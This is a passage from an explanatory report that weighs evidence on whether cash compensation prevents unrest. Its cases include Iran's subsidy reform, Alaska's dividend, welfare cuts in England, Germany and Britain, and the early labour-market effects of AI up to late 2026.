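Iranian critics complained that the payments made poor people lazy. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei (*Cash transfers and labor supply*, 2018) tested this with a survey that interviewed the same households in successive years. About 30 percent of households registered late and received their first payment three months after the others. During those months everyone faced the new prices, but only the early households had the cash. If the payments discouraged work, early households should have cut their work more than late ones, and they did not.

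The researchers also compared people for whom the payment was large relative to their income with people for whom it was small. *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (IGC, 2018), the researchers' own summary, reports that the payment minus the extra cost of energy came to 44 percent of income for the poorest fifth and 3 percent for the richest. Poorer people did not reduce their hours or leave the labour force relative to richer ones. Women and self-employed men worked somewhat more, perhaps because the money paid for childcare or helped a small business expand.

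An earlier version of the study, in Mostafavi Dehzooei's doctoral dissertation, compares early and late households and estimates that men aged 30 to 64 worked an extra 1.3 hours a week. The margin of error is about four hours either way, so the men may have worked up to three hours less. Women's employment already followed different trends in rich and poor households before 2010, which makes the gain for women less certain. Young people who received the cash worked about nine fewer hours a week, and students cut back most. Three months is also too short to show whether people would change their working lives if they expected the money to last.

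### How inflation wore the payment down

The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose. By 2014 the general price level had risen 120 percent, so the money bought less than half of what it had bought at the start. In dollars it fell further, to about $4 by November 2019 and less than 60 cents by April 2025. (Dollar figures exaggerate the loss, because prices inside Iran rose more slowly than the dollar.)

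The scheme contributed to this inflation. The law gave households half of the revenue from higher prices, but the government paid out about a third more than it collected and printed money to cover the difference. In 2012–13 the gap was about 1.1 percent of national output. Other causes were probably larger. A housing programme had cost nearly twice as much as the payments' three-year deficit, and from late 2011 tighter sanctions halved oil exports and caused the currency to fall. Salehi-Isfahani shows that inflation surged to an annual rate of 40 percent after the reform and then subsided, and that later surges followed the sanctions.

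Inflation also undid the energy price increases that the public had accepted in return for the payments. Parliament refused further increases, partly because Ahmadinejad was promising to raise the payments fivefold. Energy prices stayed fixed in rials for three years and lost more than 60 percent of their real value, so fuel was cheap again.

The poor still gained while the payments held their value. Between 2009 and 2012, the share of Iranians living on less than five dollars a day, adjusted for local prices, fell from 10.2 to 5.1 percent, although the median household was no better off. Nearly half of that decline came in the 2010 survey year, but payments began only in the last months of that year, so they cannot explain the whole decline.

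In December 2017, President Hassan Rouhani's government proposed stopping the payments, which had already shrunk, but parliament overturned the decision. IGC suggests the proposal may have helped spark protests that winter.

### The petrol price rise of November 2019

On 15 November 2019 Iran's government raised the price of petrol by 50 percent for the first 60 litres a month and to three times the old price beyond that, according to The Iran Primer. It gave the public no warning. It planned to return the money to 18 million households, but payments began only three days later, according to an account from Tel Aviv University, and did little to calm people who suspected they would never benefit. The previous year the International Monetary Fund had recommended a smaller rise combined with cash for poorer households.

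Protests broke out across the country. The authorities blocked the internet, and Amnesty International has documented 321 men, women and children killed by the security forces between 15 and 19 November.

It is tempting to put the whole difference between 2010 and 2019 down to paying people first. Iran's other two changes to petrol prices and rations in this period help to test that:

| Date | Change in petrol rules | Cash for households | Response |
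|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Rationing begins | None | Riots at some petrol stations |
| December 2010 | Rationed price up 300%, unrationed up 75% | Deposited before the rise | A few days of small protests |
| 2014 | Rationed price up 75%, unrationed up 43% | Old payments continue, nothing added | No comparable unrest |
| November 2019 | Rationed price up 50%, three times as much beyond the ration | New payments begin three days later | Nationwide protests, at least 321 killed |

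The size of the increase explains little, because the 2010 rise was larger on the whole and also covered gas, electricity and bread. Hardship explains more. Inflation had fallen to 7 percent in early 2010, whereas *The Gasoline Protests in Iran* (Zimmt, 2019) traces the decision to raise prices in 2019 to the economic crisis that followed renewed American sanctions. Paying people in advance was not always necessary, since the 2014 rise went through without new cash in a calmer year. But the 2007 riots happened during an oil boom, so a healthy economy was not always enough to prevent unrest.

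Repression is a weak explanation for the difference. The state had crushed large protests after the disputed election of 2009, and fear may have kept people at home in 2010. But in 2019 people protested even though the state was just as ready to shoot, and it then ended the protests by force.

Trust probably links these causes. In 2010 the poor trusted Ahmadinejad, and he put the money in their accounts. By 2019 Iranians had watched that money lose nine-tenths of its dollar value, so they had much less reason to trust a promise to pay later. Depositing the cash first would probably have reduced the protests of 2019, but the four episodes differ in too many ways to show by how much.

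The government repeated the mistake in January 2026. With protests under way and annual inflation above 50 percent, it offered each person a monthly credit worth about $7, paid for by ending subsidies on imports. The Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests* (2026) reports that the announcement failed to stop the protests.

### How Alaska's oil becomes a dividend

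Alaska owns much of the land its oil comes from and collects royalties from the companies that pump it. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of those royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them in shares, bonds and property. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Under a 1982 formula, about half of the average earnings over five years went to residents in equal shares, children included. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can apply.

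Alaska's Permanent Fund began with a deposit of $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion in 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The dividend comes from investments in many countries, so it does not depend on each year's oil output, and the state prints no money to pay it.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) examined whether the dividend makes Alaskans work less. It compared Alaska after 1982 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mixture of other states chosen because its labour market had moved like Alaska's before then. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people did want to work less, but that dividend spending in local shops and services created enough jobs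 to make up for it. Industries that sell to local customers did better than the rest, which fits this explanation.

Because Alaska is a single case, other events could distort the result. The state had abolished its income tax two years before the first dividend, and oil money was pouring into its budget. The payment was also only one or two thousand dollars a year, too little to live on. The finding agrees with the Iranian evidence that modest universal payments do not cause large numbers of people to stop working, but we can infer little from it about payments large enough to replace a wage.

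### The fight over the size of the dividend

The dividend was popular enough that in 1999, when the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 percent said no. But oil prices collapsed after 2014 and left the state budget billions of dollars short. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend must compete for funds like any other spending.

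A 2018 law then limited how much the state could take from the fund each year, to about 5 percent of its average value. The law did not specify how to divide that sum between the dividend and public services, so politicians have argued about it every year since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full formula, which would have paid about $3,000. In 2019 he vetoed over $400 million of other spending, including $130 million for the state university. Opponents began a campaign to recall him, and he reversed many of the cuts. The dividend that year was $1,606. In 2022, when oil prices were high, it reached a record $3,284, including an energy payment, and it fell to $1,312 a year later.

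By 2026 public services had displaced most of the dividend. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that the state drew $4.0 billion from the fund for the 2027 budget and the dividend together. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports nearly 600,000 recipients, so the $1,000 dividend cost about $600 million, or 15 percent of the draw. Splitting the draw evenly between the budget and the dividend would have paid each recipient about $3,300. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, when American prices were less than a third of today's.

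Alaska's accounts show the trade-off between cash payments and public services. The extra $200 for energy cost about $120 million, almost the same as the $115 million that schools were due to receive from surplus oil revenue, according to Smith (2026), *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government falls hardest on middle- and lower-income families. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four 10% of a $40,000 income but only 2% of a $200,000 income. But closing schools would hurt the same families, and Alaska has had neither an income tax nor a state sales tax to spread the burden differently.

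Alaska's dividend has lasted 44 years because voters defend it, but its size has depended on what else the state had to pay for. Some recent proposals would fund a dividend from AI revenue. That dividend could also have to compete with other government spending if wage taxes fell and AI revenue became a main source of government income.

### Equal payments or payments to the losers

Universal payments reach people quickly because nobody has to prove a loss. Iranian officials needed months to register people, but once the accounts existed, they delivered a supplement for higher bread prices within ten days of announcing it. Universal payments also avoid refused claims, which matters if refusals anger people, as Margalit's study of American elections may imply.

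Equal payments work well when losses are spread widely, as with higher fuel prices, but badly when a few people lose a lot. Iran's price controls held down what truck drivers could charge while their fuel bills soared, and an extra $45 a month could not cover the difference. The government had already limited the rise in diesel prices after truckers protested, and it then gave them more cheap diesel.

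Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and AI costs 500 of them their jobs and $40,000 a year each. The government has $10 million a year to spend:

| Scheme | Job losers who are paid | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to every adult | 500 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Payment to losers, all of them found | 500 | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Payment to losers, a quarter of them found | 125 | $20,000 | $2.5 million |

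The equal payment restores 2.5 percent of each lost income, while a targeted scheme that reaches every loser restores half. Even the scheme that misses three-quarters of the losers gives them, as a group, five times as much money as the equal payment does, at a quarter of the cost, but it leaves 375 of them with nothing. Targeting is better for a government that mainly wants to restore incomes, but the choice is harder if its main aim is to keep the peace.

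Targeting helps less as more people lose work. With one adult in 20 out of work, a perfectly targeted payment is 20 times as large as an equal payment to everyone from the same budget. With half the town out of work, it is only twice as large, and targeting is probably not worth the cost of deciding who qualifies. But $10 million would then give each person out of work only $2,000, a twentieth of their lost pay.

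Taxes can narrow the gap. Paying every adult $20,000 would cost $200 million, but the government could recover most of it by raising income tax on the 9,500 who kept their jobs. The tax office would target the money using wage records it already holds, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused a layoff. This works only if parliament passes the higher tax, and those who kept their jobs would see their tax bills rise whatever the size of their cheques.

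## Cuts in public support in England, Germany and Britain

If compensation prevents unrest, cutting it should cause unrest. Cuts are often easier to study than new schemes, because a government usually imposes them on the whole country at once and they affect some places much more than others. The main difficulty is that governments tend to make cuts when money is short, and the unemployment and low wages at those times could cause unrest on their own.

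### From parish relief to the workhouse

In 1834, four years after the Swing riots began, Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, or New Poor Law. It grouped parishes into unions, each under a board of guardians made up of local magistrates and a representative elected by each parish. Able-bodied people who asked for help now had to enter a workhouse, where officials deliberately made life less attractive than that of the poorest independent labourer. Supporters hoped that people who could manage without relief would find work or move elsewhere. *Welfare reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2019) notes that in 1842 relief in a workhouse cost 63 percent more per person than relief at home. The reform therefore saved money only if most people stayed out of the workhouse.

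The guardians were often less strict than the law. Melander and Miotto report in the 2021 draft of their study of crime that guardians often went on paying people at home. Some historians think the guardians disguised unemployment pay as sickness relief.

Spending still fell sharply where it had been high. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) compares payments before and after the act in 2,803 parishes and townships. Those that had paid more than £0.60 a year per resident cut their payments from £1.07 to £0.68 on average. In the others, where relief had probably gone mostly to old people and orphans, payments hardly changed. The average before the reform was about £0.80, roughly a tenth of what a labouring family earned per person.

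### Theft after the cuts

In *Welfare Cuts and Crime* (2023), Melander and Miotto used these differences to measure the effect on crime. They collected data on relief spending and criminal charges in 52 English and Welsh counties from 1820 to 1842, along with details of more than 250,000 individual charges. For every extra pound per head that a county had spent before 1834, its spending fell by an extra 50 pence afterwards. Charges followed similar trends in high-spending and low-spending counties until the reform, then rose faster in the high-spending ones.

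A county that had spent £0.80 per head would cut about £0.20 more than one that had spent £0.40. The estimates imply that it would then have about 0.2 more charges a year for non-violent property crime per thousand people, a rise of roughly a fifth on the average of about one per thousand. Across England and Wales, the reform led to an estimated 2,700 extra crimes of this kind a year, an increase of 17.2 percent. Most were thefts, and there was no comparable rise in violent crime.

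A run of bad farming years could have raised crime in the same counties that lost the most relief. Melander and Miotto adjusted for the number of farming families and for distance from London, the two main influences on earlier spending. They also looked at thefts by servants, which the court records listed separately. Servants did not normally receive relief, and their thefts did not increase. This also makes stricter policing an unlikely explanation, since constables would probably have charged more servants too.

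The evidence that winter hardship drove the thefts is less clear. The effect was about twice as large from October to April as in summer, but the courts also heard about two and a half times as many of these charges in those months, so the winter effect was no larger in proportion to the usual number of charges. Better evidence of hardship is that the winter effect grew in years when farm wages were low or food prices were high.

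The rise in crime began to fade after about five years. By then relief spending had recovered slightly, and the courts had imprisoned many offenders or transported them to penal colonies. The study does not measure whether the cuts caused unrest, because it leaves out the small mixed category of crimes that includes riots. Popular campaigns against the workhouses led to unrest in many places, but labourers could not yet vote, and the government kept the system. Workhouses survived until 1929.

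These results help explain why counties with more generous relief had more food riots between 1816 and 1830. Removing relief increased theft, which suggests that relief was still doing some good by then.

### The promised economic gains

The commission that recommended the New Poor Law argued that relief discouraged work, kept surplus labourers in the villages and burdened landowners with taxes. Clark and Page tested these claims using farm rents. Landowners ultimately paid for relief, because a farmer who owed high poor rates would offer less rent. If relief only moved money from landowners to the poor, a cut of £1 in poor rates should have raised rents by £1. If it also made labourers idle and discouraged investment, rents should have risen by more than £1.

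Clark and Page estimate that rents rose by only about £0.25 for each £1 saved. They suggest that parishes had been subsidising wages, so farmers had to raise wages when the subsidy ended. Workers did not leave the villages in noticeable numbers. A cut worth 5 percent of local wages, about twice the average, reduced a parish's population by an estimated 0.7 percent over ten years, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

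The £0.25 estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a fall in rents of about £0.40 to a rise of about £0.90. Without adjustments for farming, population density and county, the estimate is about £1.04. The researchers also had to estimate earlier rents from individual plots of land. Even so, none of their estimates shows the large economic gains that the commission promised.

The increase in theft is consistent with farmers having raised wages to replace relief. Higher wages would have helped the men whom farmers kept on, while those without winter work faced the workhouse. Neither study could observe individual incomes. Melander argues in *The impact of welfare reforms*, a 2025 University of Warwick summary, that the social costs of welfare cuts may offset part of the savings.

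### German budget cuts and the Nazi vote

In Germany the people who lost support could vote. Heinrich Brüning became chancellor in March 1930, as the Great Depression was reducing tax revenue. Foreign investors soon stopped lending to German governments, and he tried to balance the budget by cutting spending and raising taxes. He also hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to end the reparations Germany owed for the First World War. He imposed these measures by emergency decree, with little parliamentary debate.

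Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, report that between 1930 and 1932 spending fell by 8 percent in the states and 14 percent in the central government, after adjusting for falling prices. The government restricted unemployment relief and cut civil servants' pay. Meanwhile the Nazi vote rose from under 3 percent to 37.3 percent:

| Election | Nazi vote (%) | Budget policy at the time |
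|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | Under 3 | Before the cuts |
| September 1930 | 18.3 | First decree two months earlier |
| July 1932 | 37.3 | After three more decrees; Brüning had left office in May |
| November 1932 | 33.1 | New chancellor had begun modest stimulus |
| March 1933 | 44 | Hitler already chancellor; violence and intimidation |

National figures are not enough to separate the effects of the cuts from those of the Depression, because unemployment also rose, from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore tested whether the Nazi vote rose more where city spending fell more, using data from 98 cities across the four elections from 1930 to 1933. They adjusted for local unemployment and for house building, which they used as a measure of economic activity.

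Where cuts were one standard deviation deeper, the Nazi vote was about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Most of the study's other measures gave effects of between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the Nazi share were ten percentage points, for example, that would mean an extra 2.5 to 5 points. Unemployment had a less consistent link with the Nazi vote, partly because many unemployed workers turned to the Communists.

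A city might have cut its budget because its economy was collapsing in ways that the unemployment figures missed. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of each city's spending that came from the central government in 1929. Suppose one city relied on central money for 40 percent of its budget and another for 10 percent. If the government cut this money by a quarter everywhere, the first would lose 10 percent of its budget and the second 2.5 percent, whatever was happening in their economies. This method gave a similar but less precise result.

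The researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders. These districts had similar economies but different state budgets. Here too, the Nazi vote was higher where the state had cut more or taxed more. Because several methods gave similar results, local economic collapse is unlikely to explain the whole link.

The cuts still explain only part of Hitler's rise. The Nazis gained more than 15 percentage points in the September 1930 election, when the first decree was only two months old and few voters could have felt its effects. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues interpret that election as a vote against austerity, but their comparisons begin with it, so they cannot test whether austerity caused that gain. They also list other influences, including antisemitism, a banking collapse and radio propaganda.

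Health and welfare cuts were most strongly linked to the Nazi vote, and cities with more deaths also swung further towards the party. The researchers suggest that the cuts worked partly by increasing suffering. The timing weakens this idea, because they report that death rates began to rise rapidly only after 1932, by which time the Nazis had already made most of their gains.

Some of the anger was about taxes. Brüning's tax increases were proportionally largest for people on lower incomes, and districts where average income tax rates rose more swung further to the Nazis. The effect was larger in places with many civil servants and self-employed people, who had less reason to rely on unemployment relief. If a government raised taxes on people still in work to support those who had lost their jobs to AI, it might calm the unemployed but anger the taxpayers.

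Hitler attacked the decrees in mass pamphlets and promised to protect social insurance. The closest thing to a test of whether easing the cuts would have helped is the four-point fall in his party's vote in November 1932, after the change in policy. But the economy was also improving, and other countries had just agreed to end reparations, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the policy change.

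The cuts also weakened democratic government directly. Brüning relied on decrees, which made parliament less important, and historians cited in the study argue that this prepared the way for far-right rule.

### British benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

The data are better for Britain after 2010 because researchers can follow individuals as well as places. The Conservative-led government that took office in May 2010 set out to reduce the deficit left by the financial crisis. Public spending on welfare and social protection fell by about 16 percent per person after inflation. The government raised most benefits by less than inflation, reduced payments that topped up low wages, and cut housing benefit for social tenants with a spare bedroom, which critics called the bedroom tax.

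The losses were much larger in poor areas, where more people claimed benefits. The economist Thiemo Fetzer's summary of the research, *Did austerity cause Brexit?*, cites estimates that the reforms would cost Blackpool, a poor seaside town, £914 a year per working-age adult, compared with £177 in the City of London.

Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, compared how support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, changed after 2010 in districts that lost more from the cuts and districts that lost less. He estimates that the cuts raised UKIP's vote by an average of 6.5 percentage points in local elections, 3.5 in European elections and 3.8 in national ones. The result held when he used only districts where UKIP had stood almost continuously, which matters because the party did not contest every local seat and part of its rise could have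 come from putting up more candidates.

Poor districts had also suffered more from factory closures and low pay, which could have increased support for UKIP even without the cuts. Fetzer responds that these districts were poor long before 2010, but the link between UKIP's vote and low education or routine work became much stronger only after that year. This timing is not conclusive, because another change after 2010, such as rising concern about immigration, might have affected the same districts most.

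His survey evidence is more convincing because it follows people in about 40,000 households and shows when particular cuts reached them. After losing benefits, people became more likely to support UKIP, and to say that officials did not care about them or that their vote made no difference. Households affected by the bedroom tax fell behind with their rent. A general slump would not explain why people's views changed as their own benefits fell.

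Fetzer estimates that without the cuts, the Leave vote in the 2016 referendum would have been at least 6 points lower, or about 46 percent instead of 51.9, and Britain would have voted to remain in the EU. In a reply to his critics, LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), he attributes 35 points of the Leave vote to lifelong opponents of the EU and between 6 and 11 points to protest voting caused by austerity.

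This is the weakest step in his argument. The Independent's *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof* objects that he mainly uses support for UKIP to measure support for leaving the EU. The two were closely correlated across districts, but UKIP won only 12.6 percent of the vote in the 2015 general election, so most Leave voters had not voted for it. UKIP also gained voters mostly from the Conservatives. If many of those voters already wanted to leave the EU, their switch to UKIP added nothing to the Leave vote.

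The estimates for UKIP also vary widely. *Had austerity not happened*, Fetzer's 2018 summary, puts the effect of an average cut at 3.6 points in the 2014 European elections and 11.6 points in the last local elections before the referendum. But the referendum was so close that Fetzer's conclusion doesn't require the full 6 points, since even a third of that would have reduced the Leave vote to 49.9 percent.

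Colantone and Stanig found that Leave did better in regions more exposed to Chinese imports. Fetzer's study can explain why the Leave vote came years after most of those imports arrived. He shows that as the earnings of less educated workers fell behind, the state paid them more in benefits, until the cuts began in 2010. His study is close to a direct test of withdrawing compensation, although the benefits went to people on low incomes whether or not trade had harmed them.

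The people who lost benefits did not get them back by voting for UKIP. Its 2015 manifesto, like Labour's, promised to end the bedroom tax. Unlike Labour, UKIP also claimed that leaving the EU would free money for the health service. The Leave campaign blamed immigration and payments to the EU for pressure on hospitals. Anger about a domestic budget thus helped take Britain out of a system of international rules that had not caused the cuts. Anger over jobs lost to AI could likewise damage agreements that had nothing to do with those losses.

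### Budget cuts and unrest across Europe

*Austerity and Anarchy*, by Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth, compares budget cuts with social unrest and violent protest in European countries from 1919 to 2008, and finds that cuts and unrest tend to occur together.

The period includes wars, dictatorships and depressions, so the result does not depend on a single crisis or country. But comparing whole countries separates the effects of cuts from those of bad times less well than comparing districts under the same government, because a severe crisis may cause both deep cuts and angry crowds. Melander and Miotto therefore describe the result as a positive correlation.

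Studies disagree about whether cuts hurt governments. Fetzer cites work by Alberto Alesina and colleagues and by Eric Arias and David Stasavage that found no evidence of political harm. One possible reason is that governments choose when to cut, and those that expect to survive may be more willing to. Cuts could also cause protests or strengthen a small party without removing the government. Britain's Conservatives won the 2015 election outright, after five years of cuts, while UKIP's vote was growing.

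### Whether new payments would do the opposite

Evidence that cuts are harmful is only indirect evidence that new payments would help. Melander and Miotto note in their 2021 draft that cuts and increases may affect crime differently. The main reason to expect their political effects to differ is that a cut takes money from people who already depend on it and know the government is responsible, whereas responsibility for a lost job is less clear.

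A £900 cut can also affect someone more than a £900 payment. For a person living on £10,000 a year in benefits, losing £900 is a 9 percent cut in income. They may no longer be able to pay the rent, and they have good reason to be angry. A new £900 payment to a bookkeeper who has lost a £30,000 job to software replaces only 3 percent of the lost pay, which gives them little reason to be satisfied.

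The evidence on new payments points in the same direction as the evidence on cuts, but the Spanish coal agreement and Trade Adjustment Assistance had only small effects on elections. Comparing these effects with UKIP's gains is risky because the countries, parties and sums of money all differed.

The case against cutting existing support during a transition is stronger. A government whose wage tax revenue fell because of AI might cut support as Brüning did. By 1931 he had excluded nearly everyone under 21 from unemployment relief, although he partly reversed this later in the year. Young people who cannot find a first job would again be an easy group to exclude, since they have paid little into the system. But Brüning made his cuts when the economy was shrinking and Germany could not borrow abroad, whereas AI might raise output and leave a government with more to tax.

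## AI, jobs and public anger, 2022 to 2026

No government has yet had to compensate millions of people for work lost to AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most research on AI and jobs measures change from that month. The clearest losses since then have been among young people whom firms did not hire. Public anger has grown faster than the measured damage, and much of that anger is about things other than jobs.

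### The American job market in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one), according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The labour force was about 1 million smaller than a year earlier. Hourly pay rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 percent less.

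These figures rule out mass unemployment from any cause. The shrinking labour force makes the unemployment rate look slightly better than it is. About 6.8 million people were unemployed in a labour force of roughly 170 million. If the missing million had all stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6 percent. Many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement, and lower immigration also shrinks the labour force.

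The figures cannot show whether AI is holding down hiring, because they combine the jobs it adds with the jobs it removes. Factories gained 13,000 jobs, helped by heavy investment in AI, and construction firms gained 8,000. If a call centre stopped recruiting, the same total would hide the lost hiring. Economists disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought that most people who wanted work already had it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a "low hire, low fire" job market, in which people with jobs keep them and people without jobs struggle to get one.

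Long's description fits the evidence on occupations where AI can do much of the work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in these occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster than before.

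Slower hiring can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. Suppose 1 percent of workers become unemployed each month and a quarter of the unemployed find work. Unemployment settles where the two flows balance, at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.25), or 3.8 percent. If only a fifth of the unemployed find work each month, it settles at 4.8 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be affecting employment in this way, and estimate the shortfall in American jobs at more than a million. That estimate depends on what hiring would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

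### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

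Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, according to records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, people have AI carry out tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it as an aid. Employment rose about 6 percent across the sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers found no sign of economy-wide displacement.

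The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for the education that each occupation requires, which could mean either that something else is hurting graduates or that AI affects graduates' work most. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. The first versions of the study led with an estimate that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. After the researchers improved their data, that estimate became more sensitive to the method, and they now lead with the simpler comparison.

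Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One objection was that interest rates had risen steeply in 2022, just before the gap opened, and had slowed hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates reduce hiring in general but poorly explain a fall concentrated among beginners. Later data support them, since by their measure the shortfall widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after rates had peaked.

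Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. Remote work could reduce demand for beginners because they are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly away from colleagues.

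Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work were each associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the estimated effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

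Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report that the gap they found remains after adjusting for remote work. One team counts young people in jobs, while the other measures the junior share of new hires. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work also overlap so much that they are hard to separate with any method. Remote work became common in 2020, so it does not obviously explain a gap that was still widening in 2026. It could explain part of the widening, because the number of young employees at a firm that permanently hires fewer beginners will keep falling for several years. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects from AI, and their data end in 2025.

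Some business leaders forecast a crisis for 2026 graduates. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that their unemployment might be the highest in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the national household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two points to the rate, but that wider measure did not rise significantly either.

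This result conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems to. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and takes one in a hotel counts as employed, so the household survey can show healthy employment even as exposed occupations lose young workers. The payroll study itself found that overall employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 percent lower. The hotel worker may still have lost several years of higher pay, which neither measure captures.

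Broader studies have found little effect of AI on jobs. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis published on 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). An earlier Budget Lab report, summarised by Brookings, found that the mix of occupations stayed mostly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler also cite research that linked Danish workers' use of AI to their official records and found little effect on earnings or hours after two years.

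AI has probably made it harder to get a first job in some occupations, although nobody has established how much of the change it caused. It has not noticeably reduced total employment. If this continues, the main losers will be people looking for a first job. Most past compensation schemes would have missed them because they have no layoff notice or previous wage.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

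News reports of AI layoffs nearly always rely on one count, kept by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the employers' stated reasons. It began listing AI as a separate reason in 2023.

| Period | Job cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 |
| 2024 | 12,742 |
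| 2025 | 54,836 |
| January–March 2026 | 27,645 |
| April–June 2026 | 74,098 |
| July–October 2026 | 19,658 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |

The 2023 figure comes from Kandasamy's *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), the next two from Outlook Business (2026), and the rest from the firm's monthly reports. The rows sum to 214,218, which matches the total since 2023 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the latest report on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

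The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI has grown quickly but unevenly. It reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, or 40 percent of all announced cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). By October it had fallen below about 1,300, and in November it rose more than sixteenfold. The use of a technology does not rise and fall that fast, so the monthly figures mostly reflect when a few large companies made announcements.

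*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) notes that consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 job cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012, and that Procter & Gamble planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Employers in Ohio, the company's home state, announced 15,790 cuts. A large part of the job cuts attributed to AI that month therefore probably came from one company's plan, and some of those workers would have retired by 2030 anyway.

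Employers also have reasons to cite AI for job cuts. A company that says it is automating sounds more modern than one that is losing customers. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600 percent after it announced it was shifting its business towards AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, who sees no mass replacement of workers in the data. Other firms may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, so the count could miss real cases.

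Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 13,000 a month. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the cuts blamed on AI were under 1 percent of the total. All announced cuts were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. Kandasamy nevertheless treats the count as a measure of people AI has displaced, and states that it rose ninefold in 2025, although the firm's own figures show that it rose a little over fourfold.

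### What people are angry about

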